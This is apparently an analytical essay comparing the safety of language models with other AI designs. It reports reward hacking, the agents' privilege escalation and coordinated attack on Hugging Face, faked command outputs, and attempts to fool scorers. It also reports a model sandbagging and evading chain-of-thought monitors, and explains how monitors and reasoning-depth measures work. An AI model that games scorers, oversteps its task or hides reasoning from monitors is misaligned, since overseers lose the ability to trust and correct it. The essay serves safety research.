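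Byrnes explains the difference with the example of a man, Ahmed, queuing for ice cream. An observer without social instincts learns that queuing there leads to ice cream, and joins only if she already wants some. Knowing what Ahmed wants does not make her care about him, just as a hunter can understand a deer and still shoot it. Most people also have an innate desire to fit in, so seeing what others do changes what they want to do. Byrnes thinks this makes people underestimate how unusual such a desire would be in a machine.

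A brain-like AGI would get its desires from its reward function, the part of the program that decides what counts as success. Byrnes says nobody knows how to write one that would not lead a powerful system to try to kill everyone. If the function punishes bad behaviour when overseers notice it, the system can avoid punishment by either behaving well or escaping detection. Even with a good function, the system would choose plans using a learned estimate of their value, which may not match the actual reward. That reward arrives only after the system has acted, which is too late if it has copied itself elsewhere or rewritten its reward function. The system would also keep learning during use, so its desires might change after it passed a safety test.

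Byrnes argues that the feedback training used on language models would not solve this. Language models need only a little of it because pretraining has already produced sensible behaviour. If developers use too much, the model becomes less capable and produces nonsense that the rating system scores highly, such as the word "bean" repeated indefinitely. A brain-like AGI would start without sensible behaviour, so it would need heavy training by reward to become competent at all, and that training would also make it good at pursuing a badly chosen goal.

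He also explains why current language models seem mostly well behaved and why this could change. Suppose, using invented figures, that 57 of every 100 pretrained responses are nice and would stay nice, 3 are nice only until a chance to betray someone appears, and 40 are rude or incoherent. Feedback training that removes the 40 leaves the other two kinds at 95% and 5%. The ratio between them stays the same because raters can't tell them apart. Training on checkable answers, however, selects for success by any available means. If each round doubles the treacherous kind relative to the reliable kind, the odds move from 5:95 to 160:95 after five rounds, and the treacherous kind makes up 63%.

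The doubling is the assumption that most needs evidence, since a model that cheats on a coding test is not necessarily planning to betray anyone. Byrnes is uncertain how large the downside of added competence is, and thinks better training tasks could reduce it. His claim that recent models lie and cheat more than their predecessors rests partly on reports from heavy users, which are weak evidence. His case against brain-like AGI is theoretical too, because nobody has built such a system. Humans are the only working example of brain-like general intelligence, and most humans care about others. Byrnes takes this as evidence that a suitable reward function exists, and he spends much of his research looking for it.

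If Byrnes is right, the danger varies with how much of a system's behaviour comes from reward, so the argument also applies to language models. He says that a language model that reached superintelligence would need much more selection for competence, and that human text would influence it much less. His answer to people who would therefore keep using language models depends on whether doing so delays the next paradigm.

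### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, challenged Christiano's case in 2023, arguing that developers would not build the kind of agent it described. He said that Auto-GPT did not really work, and that breaking tasks into readable parts hardly ever improved results. Existing chat models, he said, already seemed to pursue a complicated mixture of aims, including flattering their users. He expected developers to train whole agents end to end, rewarding the final result in complex environments and letting training determine the steps in between. He thought this was among the worst ways AI could develop for anyone trying to make its goals match what people want. He suggested that Christiano say he favoured only a particular technique for making agents.

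Christiano replied that AI was moving strongly towards systems that imitate human steps of thought and combine them. Models did much better when they wrote out their thinking, which he attributed almost entirely to their imitating human reasoning. He offered to bet that the gaps between a model's snap judgements, its written reasoning and its use of tools would keep growing. He guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference, probably a smaller one than feedback training. He also revised his post to clarify that it was about improvements in scaffolding.

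One compromise in the same discussion was for developers to reward each step according to whether a person would approve of it, without rewarding the eventual result. This would keep more human influence than end-to-end training, but even its supporter thought it might not be competitive, in which case developers would have to reward results too.

By December 2024, Brandes feared that this had happened. He wrote *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* three months after OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning (RL) to train its reasoning model o1, and when some reports suggested the same of its successor, o3. Brandes objected to open-ended RL that made models more capable, but not to feedback training that made them more helpful without greatly increasing their abilities. He argued that open-ended RL rewards planning ahead, which encourages strategic behaviour. He also argued that it rewards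 models for exceeding human ability and makes their written reasoning less trustworthy. He still considered pure language models relatively safe, but conceded that he had perhaps been too optimistic about how much commercial effort would go into building better systems from existing models.

Training on checkable answers has since become an ordinary part of building the strongest models. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that by the summer of 2026 its training runs were so large that it could not ensure every task was solvable in the intended way.

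Habryka's forecast of how developers would train agents was more accurate than Christiano's. Christiano was right that written reasoning and tools would matter a great deal, but developers used reinforcement learning to improve how models use both, so a model that succeeds with them may no longer be only combining steps it learned from people. The accuracy of Habryka's forecast does not establish his separate judgement that the resulting agents would be among the hardest to align.

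### Cheating that training rewarded

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe many older cases of reward hacking. In one, a game rewarded a simulated racing boat for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. In another, people rated a robot arm on how well it grasped a ball, and the arm learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it looked as if it were holding the ball. This case shows that human ratings can reward deception as well as helpfulness.

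The same problem appeared in the training of OpenAI's language models. After agents from its tests attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI searched millions of records from past training and testing. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a flaw that let it write files where the original was stored, used the flaw to get the original, and submitted an exact copy. The scorer gave the copy a positive reward, so training strengthened the behaviour.

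Another agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent searched its environment, discovered that its browser had unrestricted privileges, gave itself full control of the machine and used that control to change the time. It too received a positive reward. OpenAI found that cheating rose over the training runs that contributed to the Hugging Face incident, and that this kind of probing rose during one of them. Most of the cheating was less dramatic and usually involved finding answers on public websites or in earlier versions of code.

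These cases show that the mechanism Brandes and Byrnes described operates inside language models, but not how much of the increase came from reward. OpenAI reported no matching run in which the flaws were fixed or the cheating went unrewarded. Models also became more capable during training, and a more capable model can find loopholes that a weaker one would miss. A fair experiment would be to train two copies of the same pretrained model on the same tasks, reward cheating in only one, and then test both on unrelated tasks.

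### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a known software weakness and retrieve a hidden string, or flag, as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI, the agents came from several models, and one of the research models that had begun reinforcement learning in May and June drove the main activity.

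METR, which investigates dangerous behaviour in AI systems, examined the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another. The agents discovered that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages, and they posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

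Within hours of setting up this message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. In their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the calculated flags would have passed, but the agents spent days looking for ways to deceive one. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the others.

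The agents targeted Hugging Face because records of other ExploitGym runs might have revealed how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues considered this a more important motive than stealing answers, whereas OpenAI described the agents as looking for solutions online. The difference matters because an agent that studies the scorer is learning how to fool whoever checks its work, not just taking a shortcut to an answer. Both accounts fit the reading in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), which treats the episode as reward hacking on a much larger scale.

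More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began soon joined it, although their reasoning showed that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task. According to Wijk and colleagues, they joined because the research seemed useful to the group and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". The forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* describes at least one agent that judged another agent's uploaded files to be malicious and declined to join.

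The incident counts most against the claim about goals stated in language. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were right that a language model can understand what an instruction means, but these agents understood the limits of their task and went beyond them anyway. The claim about agency also looks much weaker, since the agents made and carried out plans lasting several days. The claim about legibility held up better, because the agents wrote openly about cheating and investigators could reconstruct much of what happened. But 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%, contained commands whose output an agent had faked. The examples found were small tests aimed at the automatic scorer, though Wijk and colleagues could not rule out larger ones.

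The episode also doesn't fit neatly with Byrnes's picture of a callous agent pursuing its own reward. Some agents gave up their own chance of success for the others, which looks more like the cooperation described in human writing. Alternatively, many of them may have had little to lose, because their tasks were impossible or they expected to be disqualified for having seen a calculated flag. If they did learn cooperation from people, imitation made this attack more effective, which is a reason to doubt that human habits always make a system safer.

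OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Its figures support the claim that impossible tasks contributed. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore roughly 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI cannot remove every broken task from training, so at least this part of the combination is likely to recur.

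When OpenAI ran the test with the software and instructions that surround its commercial ChatGPT product, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell in some cases by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI made this measurement itself, on the test that had already gone wrong. The result suggests that how dangerous a model is in use depends on the software and instructions around it as well as on its training.

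Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation and could not query the main model involved. There was too much material to read by hand, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models whose agents had taken part in the behaviour under investigation. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reported that Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect the model to sabotage the work, but that the team was not confident they would have noticed it lying. The agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, although METR had earlier called for investigations into whether such behaviour could be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

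### What would count as a fair comparison

No published study compares language models as a class with reward-shaped agents of equal capability. Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, or an agent trained without human text that can do the same range of work as the models in the Hugging Face incident. The racing boat and the Lego agent show how training by reward can go wrong, but they were far too weak to compare with a modern language model.

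We therefore cannot conclude from the incident that language models are more dangerous than their successor. A brain-like AGI of the same ability might have done something worse, or its designers might have found a reward function that prevented such an attack. But the evidence does reduce the safety margin that an advocate can claim for language models, because systems of that kind did things they were expected to avoid under the 2023 arguments.

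Researchers can study some of the difference between the paradigms before a successor exists. They could start from one pretrained model, vary how much they train it with rewards for results, and compare versions that reach the same level on the abilities relevant to a hazard. If the versions trained with more reward cheated and broke rules more often, that would support Byrnes's account. If they did not, the increase OpenAI observed would look more like a side effect of growing capability or faulty tasks. Neither result would settle how a system with no pretraining on human text would behave.

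GPT-4 inside Auto-GPT and the research model behind the July attack both count as language models. Brandes and Christiano defended systems that got nearly all their abilities from human text and whose agency came from separate, readable software. Developers can get more and more of those abilities and that agency from training on results instead, while the product keeps its name, its chat window and much of its pretraining. Anyone arguing that such a system is safer than its successor has to show that the system still has the properties the 2023 case relied on.

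## Comparing written reasoning with hidden reasoning

The 2023 claim that held up best in the Hugging Face incident was that language models' reasoning is legible. That legibility depends on both pretraining and how information moves through the network. Developers could change how information moves and still build language models, but much more of the reasoning might then be hidden. Researchers can measure this difference from the design alone, before anyone trains the new model, but they can't do the same for brain-like AGI.

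### Why long reasoning passes through text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer transforms these lists and passes them to the layer above, and the output of the top layer determines the next token. *The Specter Of Neuralese* (2026), a post on Alexander's blog, says the leading models have about 100 layers.

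Hidden information can move up to higher layers and forward to later tokens, but it can return to lower layers only as a written token. If a problem needs more sequential steps than one pass through the layers allows, the model has to write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue, much as a person does long division on paper.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), written by 41 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, gives two reasons why an automated monitor might catch misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. The first is that models need to write down their reasoning on hard tasks. The second is that they often do so on easier tasks too, and researchers have found models writing "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw. The first reason is a more secure basis for oversight, because later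 training can remove a model's habit of writing down reasoning when it doesn't need to.

Many of the worst harms, such as a model secretly copying itself out of its developer's control, would probably take long planning and so leave a written trace. Korbak and colleagues do not claim that the trace would always reveal the plan. A model could write only the harmless parts of its reasoning, and some dangerous acts need little reasoning. As models improve, they can also do more without writing out their reasoning.

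Latent reasoning, also called neuralese, is multi-step reasoning that a model does in its internal numbers instead of in text. In Coconut, a method from Meta, the model feeds the numbers from its top layer back in at the bottom without choosing a token. A looped transformer runs the numbers through some of its layers several times before it writes each token. It still produces a chain of thought, but it does more computation between tokens.

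### Counting the unseen steps

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes comparing such designs by their opaque serial depth. This is roughly the number of steps a system can take one after another without producing anything people can read.

A model with 100 layers can take about 100 unseen steps for each token it writes. If it feeds its hidden state through all 100 layers 1,000 times before writing anything, it can take about 100,000 unseen steps. If it instead writes a token after each pass, it does the same amount of work but takes no more than about 100 unseen steps between tokens.

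The exact definition does not count layers, because engineers can disagree about what a layer is. It breaks the computation into a circuit of elementary operations, each of which combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one. The analyst marks the points in the circuit that people can read, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens. For each readable point *u*,

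Depth(u) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of the length of P)

A path runs from a readable input to *u* with nothing readable in between. The "max" gives the longest chain of operations that must happen in sequence. The "min" selects the shallowest circuit that computes the same result, so inefficient programming does not add depth. Opaque serial depth is the largest value of Depth(u) over all readable points. The definition also limits the circuit's size, since a huge table of every possible answer could otherwise make a long computation look short.

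By this definition, one layer takes many steps. Adding eight numbers takes three, because a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. In general, adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for their own close variant of the measure in a standard transformer:

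depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, *d* is how many numbers represent each token inside the model, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 layers, d = 8,192 and S = 131,072, the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Looping the whole stack 1,000 times raises the depth to 8.6 million. The first approximation was too low by a factor of 86 in both cases, but its ratio of 1,000 between them was right.

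These figures are upper bounds, because nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest possible circuit. They limit how much sequential reasoning could happen unseen, but don't measure how much does. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds ranging from 4,490 for the smallest model they analysed to 11,662 for the largest. Sheffield and colleagues found no openly available reasoning model above 17,000, and only slow growth in recent years.

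Other designs would change the rate of growth itself. The table omits constant factors. L and *d* are as before, T is the number of tokens, and H is the number of hidden reasoning steps.

| Design | Route for hidden information | Growth of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Up through the layers, until the next token | L × (log T + log d) |
| Recurrent network | Up through the layers, or step by step along the text | (L + T) × log d |
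| Latent chain of thought, as in Coconut | Back to the bottom layer after every hidden step | H × L × (log T + log d) |
| Unreadable memory kept between sessions | Through any number of earlier sessions | No limit set by the model's size |

All of this depends on which points count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count a token if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, provided that developers have not since added new symbols or made the tokens stand for some other kind of data. An analyst can apply this rule before training starts, but a model whose chain of thought later degenerates into gibberish keeps the same low depth score. The measure can also give a false alarm. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high because of some long but very small calculations, and Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition. A low score therefore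 means that a model has to write during long reasoning, though people may still be unable to follow what it writes.

### Why developers might prefer hidden reasoning

Text can carry far less information than a model's internal state. One of the example models that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so each token can carry at most log₂ 151,936, or about 17 bits. Inside the model, 2,048 numbers represent each token. At 16 bits per number, that is 32,768 bits, about 1,900 times as much. Much of this capacity may be redundant, but a model probably loses some information when it has to reduce a half-finished idea to one word.

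Cost also affects the choice between written and hidden reasoning. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, Kahn (2026) reports that looping can make a model cheaper to run, at a time when many businesses complain about the price of the most advanced models. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, summarises earlier OpenAI research which found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power. A developer would therefore have to pay more for the model that is easier to monitor, and customers who see only the answers would have little reason to share that cost.

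The same budget also limits how much looping is worthwhile, because each extra loop uses more compute per token and leaves less for other tokens. Repeating a layer also adds no new knowledge. *The Specter Of Neuralese* compares looping to giving a mathematician more time, which often helps less than finding a better-trained one. It also points out that models learned to reason in writing by reading people who did so, and that they have no similar record of hidden reasoning to imitate.

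The prototypes are mostly small. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from September 2026, reviews them, but it relies on an AI model's summary of papers its author had mostly not read, so the details may be unreliable. According to that summary, a looped model called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), used 32 loops on average in training and could run with 64. The later Ouro used four loops, and Loopie, the largest at 20 billion parameters, used two. In one small experiment, ordinary looped models got worse somewhere between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, although a stabilised version could be trained with twelve.

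If these results hold for much larger models, the economical number of loops is low, and the system people fear, one that reasons privately for thousands of passes, is not close. But the post's author had seen no direct test at the scale of the leading models. Looping also makes it easier to add depth later. Training an ordinary deep model is expensive because it has its full depth from the start, but developers could train a looped model with few loops and add more afterwards, if performance held up.

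### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping, also called recurrent depth, in its forthcoming model GPT-6 Astra. TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* quotes the report's claim that the technique obscures "some or all" of the model's reasoning. Hashim's (2026) *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an investigator of the Hugging Face attack, said the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety to date.

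OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in the company's leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. His statement, as quoted in the forum post, does not mention looping. Kahn reported that Pachocki and several colleagues said they had limited how much they used looping so that the reasoning stayed legible. This nearly confirms the looping, but it is a journalist's paraphrase. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treated the architecture as rumour, and in November Sheffield and colleagues still attributed the claim of looping to press reports. Looping in Astra therefore seems likely but is unconfirmed, and the limit on depth is OpenAI's own claim.

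Even if Astra does loop, "some or all" is misleading, because a looped transformer still writes a chain of thought. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 layers once, and nobody objected when developers built deeper models by adding layers.

The factor of two is less reassuring than it sounds. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. Doubling the depth could also be a substantial change. The forum post cites an estimate that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can do tasks twice as long without writing anything. At that rate, doubling the layers would allow tasks about six times as long. The post's author, who worked on that research, has little confidence in the exact number and expects loops to add less than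 real layers. The post also gives a rough estimate that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to get past monitors in one test. The two estimates measure different abilities, and neither is firm enough to establish how much a factor of two matters.

Greenblatt further objected that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with an adjustable number of loops that was set low for now. He asked whether OpenAI could easily deploy Astra at a much greater depth, and whether its design made large increases more natural in future. Knowing the current depth doesn't answer either question. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because competitors might copy the technique and take it further.

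The decline in monitorability is much better established than its cause. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that these results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. It also found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

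In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' inability to control their written reasoning as reassuring. By September, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reported figures from Astra's system card, where OpenAI publishes the model's test results. For chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9% of cases, against 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning. Astra evidently did not need to write out its reasoning for those attacks, so the strongest reason for trusting a monitor did not apply to them.

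Pachocki said in September that monitorability was getting worse for reasons that did not depend on architecture. Pachocki and fourteen co-authors later tested several possible causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They found that models reason better without writing when pretraining has made them better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' control over their chain of thought. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor in this way. The ability to reason without writing and control over the chain of thought are only indirect measures of monitorability. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at evading monitors.

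The safety advantage of written reasoning is shrinking within the present technology, which weakens the comparative argument for keeping it. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor catches 90% of serious misbehaviour in today's models and would catch 30% in a latent-reasoning successor. Keeping the present design then catches 60 more cases in every 100. If ordinary improvements to present models reduce the monitor's catch rate from 90% to 50%, keeping that design catches only 20 more, even though the successor has not changed.

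### When the text leaves things out

A more basic objection is that the chain of thought may never have been an accurate record. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes 2025 experiments in which Anthropic researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints suggested. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers without mentioning the hints.

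These results are strong evidence against relying on models' habit of writing down their reasoning. They are weaker evidence about whether models need to write it down, since a model can follow a hint without long reasoning. The test was also strict. Later work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, which Exame also reports, showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures.

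A result from the UK AI Security Institute is harder to explain away. In a security simulation, it used a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to look for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it had only a record of the actions, and 51% when it also had the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card does not give the number of records or a reason for the higher miss rate. The written justifications may have persuaded the monitor, and models from the same family may also share blind spots.

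Other studies have found that the chain of thought helps monitors catch problems that the actions alone do not reveal. An overseer still has to check the text against the model's actions, because a monitor that trusts the text without checking it may do worse than one that never sees it. This risk makes written reasoning less valuable, but hidden reasoning is still worse because a design that writes less gives the overseer less to check.

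Hidden reasoning might eventually become readable. Researchers are trying to translate internal states into words, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the hidden steps in a method like Coconut could be partly readable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Google, judged in its *Issue Brief* (January 2026) that these translation techniques do not yet provide as much insight as reading the chain of thought. It advised developers, "all else equal", to prefer designs that need written reasoning until the techniques catch up.

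### Disclosure, minimum standards and bans

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have companies report the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The reports would include internal prototypes, since a company can drop a design more easily before it has built a product on it. Outside evaluators would verify the figures. They would not need to see the designs if they could interview employees and the company gave employees a way to report false claims to them. Companies would also publish their policy on designs that allow more hidden reasoning, share the results of monitorability tests, and let outside experts run their own tests.

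Disclosure requires a company to give up some secrecy but leaves it free to build what it likes. It would have settled most of the argument over Astra within days, particularly if the report had included the greatest depth at which the model could usefully run. But a company can disclose a steady decline and continue anyway.

Requiring a minimum level of monitorability would directly target the property that matters, whatever caused it to change. Korbak and colleagues said that nobody yet knew what level would be enough. Their recommendation was looser, that developers use monitorability scores when deciding whether to train or release a model. If a score fell during training, for instance, a developer might go back to an earlier version. But a developer can't measure the score until it has a model to test, when it has already spent most of the money, and a model able to underperform deliberately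 might distort the result.

Developers may be able to raise a low score. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method, developed with two colleagues, that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The method does not use a monitor during training, so the model gets no direct practice at fooling one. It improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor through earlier training. That is encouraging, but it does not show that the method would work on a model as capable as Astra. Any required score also creates a risk that developers will train the chain of thought to look good, which the Frontier Model Forum advises against.

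A ban would have the advantage of applying before training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the reports about Astra were true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. But the published texts set no limit that firm. The Forum stated a preference that other considerations could override, and Korbak and colleagues asked developers only to consider whether to proceed with a less monitorable design and to document the decision.

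Banning looping by name would be a mistake, because it would prohibit running 60 layers twice but permit running 1,000 layers once. A limit on depth would make more sense, but it needs a number and an agreed way of counting. Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, once set the limit for text-based reasoning at 100,000 operations in sequence without readable text. By his count, one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, which would allow 250 loops. By the Brown-Cohen method, one pass through the smallest Gemma 3 model analysed, which is far smaller than GPT-3, can take up to 4,490 operations, which would allow 22 loops. Sheffield and colleagues suggest avoiding this confusion by reporting depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's depth.

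The limit on depth might also have to be very low. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute asked specialists in circuit complexity about such arguments, and they have so far agreed that a limit achieves little unless it is strict. A strict limit would affect ordinary deep models as well as looped ones, so developers would resist it.

A cap at twice the depth of GPT-4 would have allowed Astra if Pachocki's figure is right, but a standard requiring new models to be at least as easy to monitor as GPT-5.6 Sol would have stopped it, whether or not it loops.

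## Testing claims that a different design would be safer

Limits on hidden reasoning would make language models easier to oversee, but some researchers think language models are among the worse ways to build advanced AI and shouldn't be preserved. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the whole approach. Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and the advocates of guaranteed safe AI each propose a replacement.

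### The view that the present approach is a dead end

Nobody fully understands what training produces inside a language model. Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, consider this the basic fault of the current approach. In their answer to *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?* on the book's website, they call the approach a dead end for robustness and for alignment, which means making a system's goals match what people want. They accept that the approach may continue to produce more capable systems.

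They argue that developers who don't know why a model behaves well can't tell whether the reason will still hold once the model is smarter. If the model behaves badly, developers can train the behaviour away without knowing what caused it. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened users in 2023, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody yet knows exactly why.

They see no reason in principle why people could not build a superintelligence with the right goals, given much deeper understanding and different formal tools. They don't want to return to the AI of the 1950s to 1990s, which they think failed for obvious reasons. But they offer no design to test. In practice, their alternative is close to the frozen baseline, with researchers studying existing models. That would remove the hazard of stronger systems that nobody understands. It would not prevent misuse of existing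 models, violations of the halt, or faults in the eventual replacement.

A common objection is that researchers can't solve alignment without advanced systems to study. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that existing models have already misbehaved in enough unexplained ways to occupy researchers for decades. They are probably right about the amount of work, but some failures appear only in stronger systems. Nobody could have learned from studying Sydney how 700 agents would cooperate in an attack on Hugging Face. The unexplained incidents also support only the claim that the current technology is "not yet understood", which is weaker than the claim that it is a "dead end".

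### Predicting without pursuing goals

Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI. He thinks both main stages of language-model training are dangerous, because reward teaches a model to produce outcomes and imitation may teach it human drives such as self-preservation. His view of imitation is the opposite of the 2023 argument that learning from human text makes a model safer. The Hugging Face agents' readiness to help their peers may be evidence for his view.

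*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system that explains what it observes and estimates probabilities, but doesn't act to achieve goals. People could use it to speed up science, check the actions of AI agents, and study how to build more capable AI safely. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest safety argument for the system's central part, the Predictor.

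Before training, software would rewrite most text as a record of who said what. "This drug is safe" would become "the manufacturer wrote that this drug is safe", with the date and source. Whether the drug is safe would be a separate statement whose truth is unknown, and the Predictor would have to evaluate it as one possible explanation for the manufacturer's sentence. The Predictor would therefore learn to estimate how likely sentences like "This drug is safe" are to be true, whereas a language model learns to write them.

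Training would then push the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a starting set of assumptions and all the data. It would never reward an answer for its effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues express this as a symmetry of the training objective J:

J(Q) = J(σQ)

Here Q is a Predictor, and σ relabels future events that the starting assumptions treat as interchangeable, such as heads and tails in tomorrow's coin tosses. An objective that favoured Predictors for bringing about heads would score Q and σQ differently. Bengio and colleagues concede that this requirement is hard to verify from a system's behaviour, so an outside auditor would probably need access to the training process.

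Before releasing an answer, a guardrail would use the Predictor to estimate the probability *p* of harm with and without the release. It would convert both estimates into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withhold the answer if releasing it raised the log-odds by more than a threshold. This rule can allow much larger increases in risk when harm is already likely than when it is rare. Raising the risk from one in a million to one in 100,000 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds 0.4. A threshold of 1 would block the first answer and release the second, so operators would need a much lower threshold wherever the background risk is high.

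The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Among randomly initialised Predictors that meet the training objective equally well, some share will be dangerous. R is the largest such share at any level of performance, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many false reassurances that fit together, and C to be small because nothing in training rewards such a pattern. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. With the same R and a C of 100 million, the limit would be 10%. Nobody has measured either number in a trained Scientist AI.

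The theorem is therefore a reason to build and test the system, but it does not show that the system is safe. Bengio and colleagues state what the rewriting software must do but do not supply a finished algorithm. LawZero lists theoretical work, a non-technical overview and experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, in which the models could identify where researchers had disturbed their internal activity. This is useful safety research, but it does not test the Predictor. In July 2026, LawZero received computing resources from Nvidia to train and evaluate core components. Two months later it secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from November 2026, says that LawZero plans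 to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI therefore has no published capability level to compare with that of language models.

If the design worked, it would remove the hazard of a system that develops hidden goals of its own. LawZero's plain-language summary, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), says the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the Predictor. Such an agent could be a program that lists possible actions, uses the Predictor to estimate how likely each one is to make the program's owner rich, and carries out the one most likely to do so. The program as a whole would then pursue a goal, even though the Predictor would still have none.

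Honesty is a separate difficulty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an honest answer as one that reports what the system thinks most probable. Developers can't see those beliefs directly, so they might reward true answers and hope that honesty follows. The paper warns that a system trained this way may still be dishonest in situations unlike its training. For instance, a system could pass every test on which its examiners are right by reporting whatever they believe.

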